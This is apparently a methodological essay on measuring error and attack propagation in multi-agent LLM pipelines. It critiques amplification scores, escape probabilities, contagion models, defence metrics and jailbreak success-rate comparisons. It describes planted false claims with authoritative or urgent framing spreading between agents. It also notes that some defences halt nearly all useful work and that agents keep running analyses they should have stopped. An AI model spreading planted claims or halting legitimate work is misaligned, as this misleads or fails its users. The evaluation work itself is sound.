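Jamshidi and colleagues track a score instead of a yes-or-no label. They split each output into single claims, rate how poorly reference facts support each one, and average the ratings. From these scores they compute the relative change between neighbouring agents, the difference between the last and first scores, and the amplification factor, which is the last score divided by the first. In their chains of three agents, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, which gives a difference of −0.150 and an amplification factor of 0.645. In chains of two, the factor was 0.837.

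An agent can lower such a score by adding correct claims, without removing any errors. If the analyst in the log had added eight correct claims to its eight, the share of wrong claims would have dropped from 25% to 12.5%, but both wrong claims would have remained. Amplification should therefore be reported with the number of wrong claims, and preferably with the peak as well. In the log, one wrong claim became four and then one again, and comparing only the first and last steps misses that rise.

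The factor of 0.645 also reflects both correction and the apparent switch from GPT-5.3 to Llama-3-70B along the chain. A separate comparison of six model orders in the same paper helps separate the two effects. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 in first position. Final scores were 0.326 and 0.338 in chains that ended with GPT-5.3, and 0.263 and 0.271 in chains that ended with Llama-3-70B. So somewhat more than half of the fall seems to remain when the same model produces the first and last outputs, and the rest is associated with the switch to Llama.

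The same comparison casts doubt on the paper's main trade-off, that agents remove unsupported claims but lose some factual accuracy. Accuracy was 0.789 and 0.791 in the chains that ended with GPT-5.3, and 0.769 and 0.772 in those that ended with Llama. GPT-5.3 had about the same accuracy in first position as the chains it ended. The lost accuracy may therefore come from the last model rather than the correction.

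To measure recovery, the paper matches each claim with its closest counterpart in the next agent's output. Of the matched and missing claims it classified, 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% weakened, 21.3% unchanged, 7.3% amplified, 11.4% deleted and 1.6% transformed. The other 3.8% were correct claims that the next agent damaged or needlessly removed. The paper defines the recovery rate as the share of hallucinated claims that later stages correct. Excluding the 3.8%, that rate is about 37% if only corrections count, 57% if weakened claims also count, and 69% if deletions count too. The writer in the log recovered by deleting Boeing's costs, which is fine unless the reader asked for them.

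The damaged claims don't belong in a recovery rate, because they had no initial error to recover from. They matter for deciding whether another agent is worth having, but a tester would also need to know how many correct claims stayed correct, and the paper's classification has no category for those correct claims.

### Time to detection

In the log, the first signal came three stages after the fault. Testers can also measure this delay in seconds, tokens or money. Averaging the delay only over runs with a signal makes a poor detector look quick. Suppose a reviewer notices four errors out of ten after one stage and never notices the other six. The average delay for the noticed errors is one stage. The share of errors noticed by each stage is more informative, and here it is 40% after one stage and still 40% at the end.

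Natural errors can take many steps to surface. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures in Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs with the decisive mistake labelled. The median distance from a fault's origin to its first symptom was 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the maximum 126. With a tail that long, the mean is a poor guide to a typical run. The origin was also hard to pin down. It matched the labelled mistake in only 40 of 88 runs, and in 37 it came earlier, by a median of three steps. Injected faults avoid this difficulty because the tester knows where they entered.

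Some studies record whether an error was detected before a deadline instead of when it was detected. Mishra reports that the complete detection system flagged all injected errors, counting any warning before the final stage as a detection. A late warning may still come in time to stop the report, but it counts the same as one at the first handoff, even though several stages may have built on the error by then.

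*From Spark to Fire* measures the effect of delaying an intervention by counting the rounds of conversation that contained the error before the intervention. The average was 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The paper presents this as evidence that errors become harder to reverse with time. However, the count stops at the intervention, so it would rise in the same way even if late corrections worked as well as early ones. A test of reversibility would send the same correction at different times and compare the error coverage a few rounds later.

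### Failures without a signal

The logged run failed because the summary was wrong, but not silently, because the reviewer had asked about the 8.3%. The failure would probably count as silent under the definition in *When Messages Go Wrong*, which requires that the run continue after the fault without immediate rejection or termination and fail in the end. The analyst accepted the figure straight away, and the reviewer questioned it only two stages later. Both definitions are sensible, but a tester has to say which one applies.

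Under the study's definition, 1,722 failures were silent. That is 20.7% of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, and 15.6% of the 11,022 injected runs with such records. The first percentage measures how often a failure comes without a warning, and the second measures how often a fault leads to a silent failure. One can change without the other. If a defence turned half of the other 6,613 failures into successes but left the silent ones unchanged, the first percentage would rise to 34% and the second would stay at 15.6%.

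The type of fault made an enormous difference:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
| --- | --- |
| Partial content | 76.2% |
| Corrupted content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message | 10.0% |
| Lost request for action | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence handoff | 0% |
| Missed deadline | 0% |

The software detects a lost message because the receiver is left waiting, but a partial message can look normal. Partial content produced 69.6% of the silent failures, so the overall 20.7% depends heavily on the mix of faults. A test suite that only dropped messages would have found almost no silent failures in the same pipelines.

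The missing records also make the silent share of failures uncertain. Roughly 12,700 of the runs with an applied fault failed, and about 4,400 of those failures have no complete detection record. The silent share of all failures could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those 4,400 were silent, to 48%, if all were.

One of the study's examples shows what a silent failure can look like. In a task on the Reddit-like forum, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence to arrive.

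### 346 altered figures in four stages

Singh and Pawar traced planted errors through the filings pipeline in more detail than most studies do. Their script altered 346 figures across 140 questions, two or three per question, right after the researcher finished. In the first experiment, they ran two detectors on every stage's output. One was a GPT-4o judge that looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings. The other was a program that compared the numbers in the text with the reference answers, the supporting evidence and the researcher's original output.

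| Output | GPT-4o judge | Number comparison | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The paper concludes that each rewriting makes errors harder to detect. That is plausible when a figure becomes "significant cost headwinds". But a detector also can't flag a figure that has disappeared, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 346 remained in the text at each stage of this experiment.

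The third experiment gives such numbers for a pipeline with the same roles and a different model. Without any checks, 60.7% of the planted figures were in the final report. If figures disappeared at the same rate in the first experiment, the judge flagged about 84% of those still there at the end, compared with 72% at the start. This comparison favors the judge, which may also have been credited for flagging a conclusion after the figure itself had gone. Still, the drop from 72.0% to 50.9% can't be taken to show that errors became harder to detect until the vanished errors are removed from the denominator. The same correction is needed for the 82 figures, 23.7% of the total, that the paper describes as surviving undetected by either method.

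In about 30 of the 346 cases, both detectors missed the error at one stage, but at least one found it at a later stage.

In the second experiment, four other models did the judge's task on the researcher's output, where the figures were still raw. They found between 51.4% and 87.0% of the errors. All four were better at spotting altered percentages than altered dollar amounts. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, found 98.0% of the percentages and 85.6% of the dollar amounts, presumably because a large company's costs can be 15% higher without looking odd. Dollar amounts made up 270 of the 346 figures, so the same models would have had higher detection rates on a suite with a larger share of percentages.

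The third experiment compared no check, a check of the finished report, and a check at each of the three handoffs. The checks were programs that matched numbers against the reference data.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted figures in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
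| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The checks at the handoffs flagged 266 of the 346 figures (76.9%), but the pipeline corrected only 54.0% of all 346. In 87 of the 266 flagged cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one did not replace it. With no checks, the pipeline still corrected 26.6% of the figures, perhaps because the researcher had written some of them twice and the script changed only one copy. Checking therefore raised the correction rate by about 27 percentage points.

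The quality score fell from 4.44 with the final check to 3.93 with checks at the handoffs. Singh and Pawar explain that the scoring model judged only internal consistency and had no access to the true figures. A smooth report built on the incorrect $71.2 billion can therefore score higher than an accurate one that leaves the figure out, which is a good reason not to judge a defence by such a score.

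The size of the fall is also doubtful. The final check could not change the report, so the first two columns should differ only by chance, yet their quality scores differ by 0.28. The score with checks at the handoffs is only 0.23 lower than the score with no check. The 2.3-point reduction in planted figures with the final check is probably due to chance too.

A planted error survives if the report contains a number within 2% of the planted one. A report with the phrase "costs rose" but no number counts as free of the error, even though the claim is based on the planted number. The survival rates therefore probably understate the share of reports affected by a planted number, with or without checks.

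### Escape probabilities must be conditional

An escape probability is the chance that an error which reaches a check gets past it. Singh and Pawar report detection rates of 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% for the three checks at the handoffs, which they turn into escape probabilities of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. They then multiply these to predict how many errors get through:

$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$.

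The paper compares this 10.6% with the 16.2% of figures that appeared in the final report and attributes the difference to numbers whose format changed. But the product should predict the share of errors that passed all three checks. The paper reports that at least one check flagged 76.9% of the figures, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the prediction.

The counts suggest why. The first check flagged 75.4% of 346 figures, or about 261, and missed 85. All three checks together flagged 266, so the second and third added only 5 of those 85, about 6%. If the published escape probabilities applied to errors that the first check had missed, the later checks would have caught

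$1 - 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 57\%$

of them, or about 48 figures. The 51.7% and 10.7% therefore appear to be shares of all 346 figures. On that reading the second check raised about 179 flags, nearly all of them on figures that the first had already flagged and the analyst had passed on anyway.

The general rule is that each escape probability has to be conditional on having escaped the earlier checks. With $E_k$ for "escapes check $k$",

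$P(\text{escapes all three}) = P(E_1) \times P(E_2 \mid E_1) \times P(E_3 \mid E_1, E_2)$.

For the published data, the first factor is 85/346, or 24.6%, and the product of the other two is 80/85, or 94.1%. Multiplying all three gives 80/346, or 23.1%. For each check, the tester should list how many unflagged errors reached it and how many of those it caught. Neither count should include errors that a stage dropped on its own before the check.

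Errors that escape the checks also don't always reach the reader. If the 23.1% of planted figures that escaped had stayed in the text as often as figures in the unchecked pipeline did, 14.0% of all planted figures would be in the final report ($0.231 \times 0.607$). The observed rate was 16.2%, and the difference would be errors that a check flagged but a later stage used anyway. This reconstruction is rough because the figures that escape may not be typical, but it accounts for the result better than the product does.

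The correction lends some support to Singh and Pawar's advice to put the first check right after the researcher. But their forecast that 8% to 12% of errors would survive a six-agent pipeline with checks no longer holds, because it relies on the same product. More copies of a number matcher will do little to catch errors that the first copy couldn't match. A later check is worth having if it fails on different errors, for instance because it reads the filing or recalculates the trend.

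### A model of contagion

Multiplying along a chain doesn't work when agents read one another's output in both directions. For such cases, *From Spark to Fire* borrows from models of epidemics. Each agent $i$ has a probability $s_i(t)$ of having adopted the error in round $t$, and the average over all agents is the error coverage. The probabilities change from one round to the next according to

$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + (1 - s_i(t))\left[1 - \prod_j (1 - \beta a_{ij} s_j(t))\right]$.

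The value of $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$ and 0 otherwise. The transmission probability $\beta$ is the chance that an agent adopts the error from reading one agent that has it, and the recovery probability $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. The first term covers agents that had the error and keep it, and the second covers agents that didn't have it and adopt it from at least one neighbour.

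Take three agents that all read one another, with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, and give the error to the first. Coverage starts at 33%. After one round, the first agent still has the error with probability 0.8, and the other two have it with probability 0.3, so coverage is 47%. In the next round, the second agent's probability becomes

$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times [1 - (1 - 0.3 \times 0.8)(1 - 0.3 \times 0.3)] \approx 0.46$.

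The third agent's is the same, the first agent's falls to 0.67, and coverage reaches 53%.

Whether a small error grows at first depends on the condition

$\beta\rho(A) > \delta$.

Here $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the matrix of connections, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. Roughly, it is the factor by which the number of routes through the graph grows with each extra step. When every agent reads two others, the routes double at each step and $\rho(A) = 2$. In the example, $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ is larger than the recovery probability of 0.2, so the error grows. With a recovery probability of 0.7, the error would shrink, and coverage would go from 33% to 30% in the first round.

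The condition fails for the filings pipeline, which is a one-way chain. No route returns to an earlier step, so every route ends and $\rho(A) = 0$. Under the condition, no error could then grow, whatever the transmission probability. Yet coverage reached 92% in the paper's own experiment with a one-way chain of five agents. For a chain, the tester should use the probability that the error passes each handoff instead of the spectral radius.

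The growth condition isn't a good pass mark for a defence either, because an error can meet it and still barely spread before the run ends. The paper fitted the model to a star and a mesh of agents, each with no defence and with two settings of the paper's own defence. In the star, the stricter setting reduced $\beta$ from 0.42 to 0.04 and final coverage from 80% to 4%. All six fits, including that one, still met the condition because the fitted recovery probability was zero.

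It is hard to judge from the published fits how well the model describes real pipelines. In the main test, a random codeword spread among five agents for five rounds, with 20 trials per topology. The fitted curves follow the observed coverage closely, but each fit adjusts two parameters to match four points. Each fit also starts every agent at the same adoption probability, so it ignores where the error entered. On logs of the actual attacks, the mean squared error was 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points of coverage.

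The fitted transmission probability $\beta$ ranged from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the one-way chain. The paper interprets $\beta$ as the susceptibility of the agents, separate from the topology, but then it should stay about the same when the topology changes. A more convincing test would fit $\beta$ and $\delta$ in one topology and predict coverage in another.

Part of the trouble may be that the model treats every exposure as an independent attempt. If an agent reads messages from two colleagues with the error, each with a transmission probability of 0.5, the model gives it a 75% chance of adopting the error. The right number is 50% if the agent would react to both messages in the same way, and could be well above 75% if it takes their agreement as confirmation. The model also treats repeated exposures over time as independent. With $\beta = 0.3$, an agent that reads the same wrong claim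 for five rounds has an 83% chance of adopting it, even if it rejected the claim in the first round for a reason that still holds in the fifth. The paper describes the growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

### Predicting the whole from its stages

Yu and colleagues measure each stage's response separately and then combine the measurements. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), uses differences between a clean and a faulted run, graded from 0 to 1 in the same four error categories that their judge uses.

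For each stage, REPA fits two tables of coefficients to paired runs. The first describes how differences in the outputs of earlier stages, or in the outside information, affect the stage's input. The second describes how a difference in the input affects the output. To predict a new case, the model starts with the measured difference where the error enters and works forward through the stages in execution order. It uses its own predictions for the intermediate stages, so it needs no observations from them.

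A version with one category shows the arithmetic. Suppose the altered cost makes a difference of 0.5 in the analyst's input, and the analyst passes on 80% of any difference, which gives 0.40. The writer passes on half, which gives 0.20. The summariser's input takes up 30% of the analyst's difference and 60% of the writer's:

$0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.24$.

If the summariser passes on 90%, the predicted difference in the final text is about 0.22. Half of that difference comes directly from the analyst's table, so improving the writer could remove at most half of it. Measuring only the final text wouldn't reveal this.

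REPA multiplies along each path, as Singh and Pawar do, but it estimates each stage's response from the differences that actually reached that stage. This avoids the mistake with the escape probabilities. REPA assumes that responses are proportional, so doubling the difference in a stage's input doubles the difference in its output. A stage that accepts a cost 13% too high but rejects one ten times too high would break this assumption.

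Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on questions they had not used for fitting. They used a rank correlation to compare predicted and observed propagation strength across their test conditions. It equals 1 when both rank the conditions in the same order. The alternative, direct regression, predicts the difference in the final output from the difference at the source and ignores the stages in between.

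| Model in the pipeline | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct regression | Mean absolute error, REPA | Mean absolute error, direct regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, the rank correlation was 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression, but the absolute errors were almost as large as before. REPA can help a tester decide which conditions to examine first, but a predicted value of 0.22 doesn't mean 22% of the reports will be wrong. The scores measure how much the text changed, and a large change in wording can leave the answer intact.

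A variant of REPA also helped find where a fault began. It subtracts from each stage's deterioration the part that earlier stages explain, then picks the stage with the most deterioration left. In a test where one agent's function was switched off, it located the fault in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the stage with the largest change.

The correlation of 0.84 warrants caution because the model that scored the differences for these predictions was given information about the injected error, along with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. This information may have made its scores more consistent from stage to stage than a blind judge's would have been.

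The comparison with direct regression was also uneven. REPA used information about where each error entered, while the regression used a single set of coefficients for errors in the shared input and errors at one agent. Errors in the shared input did far more damage in these workflows, so this information alone could improve the ranking considerably. A regression with separate coefficients for each entry point would show how much of REPA's advantage comes from following the error through the stages.

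## How scoring rules change failure and prevention rates

The rules for turning each run's labels into failure and prevention rates can make the same defence look excellent or nearly useless. Suppose a tester plants the $71.2 billion figure in 100 runs of the filings pipeline without a defence and in another 100 runs with one. Each run ends in a correct report, a wrong report that contains the planted error, or a halt with no report.

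| | Correct | Wrong | Halted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the defence | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| With the defence | 40 | 10 | 50 |

These counts support at least five scores:

| Score | Without | With | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-infection rate (runs whose final output lacks the planted error) | 40% | 90% | 50 points better |
| Wrong reports | 60% | 10% | 83% fewer |
| Correct share of the reports delivered | 37% | 80% | 43 points better |
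| Safe completion rate (runs with a usable output free of the planted error) | 35% | 40% | 5 points better |
| Wrong reports and halts together | 65% | 60% | 8% fewer |

The prevention rate is the share of failures seen without a defence that no longer occur with it. Here it is 83% if only wrong reports count as failures and 8% if halts count too. The net effect of the defence was to replace 50 wrong reports with 45 halts and 5 correct reports.

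The choice of score depends on how bad a halt is compared with a wrong report. If a missing report has a penalty of 1 and a wrong report has a penalty of $c$, the total penalty is $60c + 5$ for the undefended runs and $10c + 50$ for the defended runs, so the defence lowers the penalty on these runs when $c$ is above 0.9. For financial reports, $c$ is probably above 0.9, but it may not be for a pipeline that has to answer before a deadline.

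### Good halts and bad halts

Runs that count as halted include both correct stops, such as a reviewer stopping the report because it can't verify the cost, and faults, such as a program crashing on an unexpected comma. Testers should record why each run stopped and check whether the pipeline also stops when it ought to continue.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) scores both decisions to continue and decisions to stop or change course. Agents carry out industrial analyses in several steps, and they must stop or change course if a preliminary check fails, for example because a measuring gauge is unreliable. Many tasks come in matched versions, with data that make continuing right in one version and wrong in the other. Averaged over 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92% of the matched cases where they should have continued and in 19% of those where they should not have.

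Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The highest-ranked agent's accuracy rose from 23% to 79% where continuing was wrong, but fell from 82% to 67% where continuing was right. Continuing was correct in 248 decisions, and stopping or changing course was correct in only 52, so the agent's overall accuracy fell from about 72% to 69%. The benchmark's combined score, which also covers methods and numerical results, rose from 0.66 to 0.72. The permission can therefore appear to help greatly, help a little or do harm, depending on which of these measures is reported.

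Scoring a pipeline that does nothing is an easy way to find a bad scoring rule. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of the requests are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response to them as a success. An agent that always returned nothing scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Similarly, a filings pipeline that always delivered a blank page would have a non-infection rate of 100% and a safe completion rate of zero.

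### Ninety percent non-infection and no usable output

The same gap appears in the defence results of *From Spark to Fire*. The paper tests its own defence, which checks the claims in each message, in three modes (speed, balanced and strict) and compares them with three other defences. These are self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own output before sending it; AGrail, which replaces messages it classifies as unsafe with a placeholder; and a control-flow guard, which checks whether one agent is allowed to hand over to another.

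These are the results for LangGraph, a star, when the false claim has authoritative framing. Each row covers 120 runs.

| Defence | Non-infection rate | Safe completion rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reflection | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| AGrail | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Control-flow guard | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Speed mode | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Balanced mode | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| Strict mode | 85.0% | 85.0% |

AGrail and the control-flow guard have the highest non-infection rates and the lowest safe completion rates. With each, 108 of 120 runs avoided the planted claim, but none produced a usable output free of it. Even self-reflection had one safe completion.

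AGrail evidently also stopped much work that would have gone well. A plainly worded claim rarely succeeded against AutoGen even without a defence. With AGrail, no AutoGen run contained that claim at the end, but only 8.3% of runs ended in safe completion, compared with 96.7% with self-reflection. The paper uses versions of AGrail and the guard adapted to this setting, so the results are weak evidence of how they perform elsewhere.

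Leaving out halted runs can also distort estimates of how many tokens a defence uses. The paper reports 13,323 tokens per safe completion for the control-flow guard and 21,227 for the speed mode. Those averages cover only runs that ended in safe completion, and about 93% of the guard's safe completions came from plain-attack runs. If the other runs used as many tokens, the guard would use about 82,000 tokens per usable output and the speed mode about 24,000. Halted runs may well use fewer tokens, so 82,000 is probably too high, but a fair comparison has to include them.

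### Recomputing the averages

The paper averages each defence over three frameworks and three attacks: the plain claim, the authoritative one and the urgent one. The plain claim mostly failed even without a defence, so a third of the average comes from runs in which the defence had little to prevent. The table below gives the averages without those runs, along with the lowest score for any combination of framework and attack.

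| Defence | Non-infection, all attacks | Non-infection, without the plain attack | Lowest non-infection | Safe completion, without the plain attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| AGrail | 79% | 69% | 37% | 1% |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 68% | 40% | 2% |
| Speed mode | 89% | 86% | 58% | 84% |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 90% | 77% | 89% |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 77% | 91% |

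Self-reflection prevented almost nothing, because its 32% score is about what the same three frameworks averaged without any defence. That undefended non-infection rate comes from the paper's separate attack experiment, and it falls to about 2% when the plain attack is excluded. Self-reflection may even have done harm on LangGraph, where the plain claim succeeded in 26.7% of runs with self-reflection but in no more than 12% of undefended runs on any type of task.

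Depending on the mix of attacks, self-reflection's score would range from 6% with no plain attacks to 85% with only plain attacks. The paper's own defence is much less sensitive to the mix, but its speed mode still drops from 89% on average to 58% on LangGraph with authoritative framing. The attack mix is part of the scoring rule, so a tester has to justify it. Equal weights for the three framings are convenient, but an attacker who knows that plain claims fail will not use them a third of the time.

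Comparing each defense with the undefended runs removes some of this dependence. The speed mode reduced infections by about 85% whether or not the plain attack is counted, because plain attacks add few infections to either the defended or the undefended runs. Self-reflection reduced infections by 1% with the plain attack and about 3% without it.

The mix of accidental faults affects prevention rates in the same way. *When Messages Go Wrong* tested one defence that resends lost messages and suppresses duplicates, and another that checks evidence and fetches it again if necessary. Of the 106 failures that occurred without a defence, resending and suppression prevented 72 (68%) and the evidence check prevented the other 34 (32%). Each defence prevented every failure of the kind it was built for, so the evidence check's lower rate reflects the mix of faults in the test. With twice as many evidence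 faults, the rates would have been about 51% and 49%.

### Which runs to divide by

Suppose a tester schedules 200 faults, of which 180 reach their targets. For 120 of those 180, the matched clean run succeeded, and 72 of the 120 fail with the fault. For the other 60, the clean run failed too, and 54 of them fail with the fault. The tester can report any of the following:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
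| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures after an applied fault, per scheduled fault | 126 / 200 | 63% |
| Failures per applied fault | 126 / 180 | 70% |
| Failures per applied fault whose clean run succeeded | 72 / 120 | 60% |
| Rise in the failure rate over the clean runs | (126 − 60) / 180 | 37 points |

Dividing by scheduled faults makes a pipeline look sturdier whenever the injection tool misses. Dividing by applied faults fixes that, but it blames the fault for tasks that the pipeline couldn't do anyway. The third rate is what *When Messages Go Wrong* calls clean-conditional loss:

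$L_{\text{clean}} = \dfrac{\text{applied faults where the faulted run fails and the clean run succeeds}}{\text{applied faults where the clean run succeeds}}$.

The robustness score in MAS-FIRE is essentially one minus this loss. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, the loss is 96.5% to 97.2% for the Sequential and Hierarchical pipelines and 36.8% to 61.6% for Flat, depending on the model.

Clean-conditional loss ignores the 6 pairs in the example in which only the clean run failed, even though those pairs indicate how much results vary by chance. As with any measure that selects successful clean runs, the tester needs a second clean run to estimate how much of the loss is due to chance. Alternatively, the tester can report the rise in failure rate over the clean runs, which counts changes in both directions.

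Rates that divide by the number of failures are the most misleading when pipelines differ in how often they fail. With complete detection records, silent failures occurred in 17.6% of all Sequential runs and 16.6% of all Flat runs. As a share of failures, though, they were 18.6% for Sequential and 51.6% for Flat, which makes Flat look far worse. Flat's share was higher because its extra evidence path had removed most of the other failures.

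Leaving out malformed outputs can have an equally large effect. For the final stage in Rahman's experiment, it would raise the success rate with clean evidence from 42% to 100%, but an automated pipeline has to handle them too.

### What counts as a failed run

Even the denominator is of little use if two testers disagree about what a failure is. *When Messages Go Wrong*, for example, scored the forum task as a failure because evidence was missing, although the answer was right. Requiring evidence is sensible for a pipeline whose decisions someone may have to defend later. But deleting required evidence then produces failures partly by definition, which will mislead a reader who cares only about answers. Testers should separately record whether the answer was correct and whether the evidence was complete, and state which combination counts as success.

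Scoring rules also differ in whether a run fails when any stage goes wrong or only when the final output does. In one of the study's defence experiments, the Flat pipeline completed every faulted task without a defence, but 97.2% of the runs contained an incorrect acceptance of evidence. Its failure rate was therefore zero under the final-output rule and 97.2% under the any-stage rule. Checking the evidence removed those acceptances, but a suite that scored only final outputs would have shown no benefit because the success rate was already 100%. It also would not have shown that the pipeline was depending entirely on its second path.

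An any-stage rule also becomes stricter as a pipeline grows. The three stages in Rahman's experiment succeeded 51%, 52% and 42% of the time with clean evidence. When a malformed or missing output at any stage counted as a failure of the whole sequence, 43 of the 60 clean sequences failed. If the stages had failed independently at those rates, only about 7 sequences would have succeeded instead of 17. Adding a fourth stage can raise the any-stage failure rate but cannot lower it, even if that stage corrects the final answer.

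Peng and colleagues use separate measures for the two levels. Running an analysis that the data don't permit counts as a wrong decision even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. Expert reviewers examined a sample of reports from 11 agents and estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). The agents made far more wrong decisions than that while working, so judging them by their logs alone would overstate how many bad conclusions reach a reader.

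Detection and correction also need separate scores, because the pipelines in Singh and Pawar's experiment and in Rahman's both flagged more problems than they corrected. A flag is useful if a person will act on it before publication, but if the pipeline publishes without waiting for review, a flagged error does as much damage as an unflagged one.

### Partial credit

A yes-or-no score treats a slightly wrong percentage the same as an invented crisis, so some tests grade the size of an error. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) measures how close a reported number comes to the attacker's target and counts the attack as successful if the difference is at most 10%. This allows for rounding, but the limit has to be smaller than the gap between the true and planted values. If costs are 40% of revenue and the tester plants 43%, the true value is only 7% away from the planted one, so a correct report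 would count as a successful attack. The paper varies its limits to see how the results change, and other testers should do the same.

Scores that add up points can hide the planted error. If a report earns one point for each of ten items and gets only the direction of costs wrong, it scores 0.9 and passes at any threshold up to 0.9. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent test with graded scores of this kind, counts a task as passed at 0.75. Its ranking of models changes little when the threshold moves to 0.70 or 0.80, but more at 0.90, where the rank correlation with the original order falls to 0.74. In a cascade test, a run should fail if the planted error appears in the report, regardless of its other points. Partial credit can then describe the quality of the runs that pass.

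### Success on every repetition

A safe completion rate of 40% could mean that the pipeline always succeeds on 40% of the tasks, or that it succeeds 40% of the time on every task. With three independent repetitions per task, 40% of tasks succeed all three times in the first case, and $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ do in the second. The share that succeed at least once is 40% in the first case and 78% in the second. Researchers often write these shares as pass^k, for success on all $k$ repetitions, and pass@k, for success on at least one.

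Real results lie somewhere between these extremes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when success was required in all three trials instead of at least one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats the at-least-one score as an optimistic bound on what a model can do and the all-trials score as a pessimistic one. It criticizes many papers for reporting only single-attempt success, too often from one run.

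If a task has $c$ successes in $n$ runs, the usual estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$\binom{c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$.

*AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with 8 successes in 10 runs, where the estimate for $k = 8$ is $1/45$, or 2.2%. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. The formula is right on average over many tasks, but its estimate for a single task is very unstable when $k$ is close to the number of runs, $n$. With 9 successes in 10 runs the estimate is 20%, and with 10 it is 100%. A small $k$, such as 3, is safer unless $n$ is much larger than $k$.

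Although a user wants the pipeline to work every time, an attacker may need only one success, so the relevant security score is the share of tasks on which an attack succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts. The tester should choose $k$ based on how many attempts an attacker could plausibly make.

### Large reductions and harm to clean runs

A defence that cuts wrong reports from 60% to 10% and one that cuts them from 6% to 1% both achieve a relative reduction of 83%. The absolute reductions are 50 and 5 percentage points. Relative reductions are useful for comparing defences on similar attacks, but only absolute reductions show how many reports change.

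Even the absolute figure applies only to runs with a fault. Suppose again that the researcher's figure is wrong in 2% of runs, and that the defence from the opening example handles those errors as it handled the planted one. In 10,000 runs, 200 have a wrong figure, and the defence prevents 100 wrong reports and adds 90 halts. If it also halts an extra 3% of the other 9,800 runs, it loses 294 reports that would have been correct. A wrong report would then have to be nearly four times as bad as a missing one for the defence to be worthwhile, up from 0.9 times when only runs with a fault were counted.

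The defence tables in *From Spark to Fire* cover only attacked runs, so they don't directly show how the defences affect harmless tasks. Several papers on defences do report results on harmless tasks. *SafeFlow* (2026), which presents a defence for multi-agent systems, reports the attack success rate, task completion, false positives and a score for matched safe and harmful cases. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) compares two versions of a defence that learns from its failures. In one attack setting, the version with the lower attack success rate (4.8%) completed 92.1% of harmless tasks, while the other completed 94.8%. Which version is better depends on how common attacks are.

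A single score can include some of this harm. *SafeHarness* (2026) reports the share of attacked tasks that are both completed and safe, which is close to safe completion as used here, so a system that refuses every task scores zero. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) also favours measures of the trade-off over defence success alone, since a defence can look secure because the agent has stopped doing useful work. Clean runs still need a separate score, because a defence may behave differently when there is no attack to detect.

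### Comparing success rates from different studies

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for comparing attack success rates from different papers. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. Most of their examples are jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse.

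Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and succeeded if the most promising one was harmful, while the older method drew a single response. Even if each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time, so the comparison can't show which method is better per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

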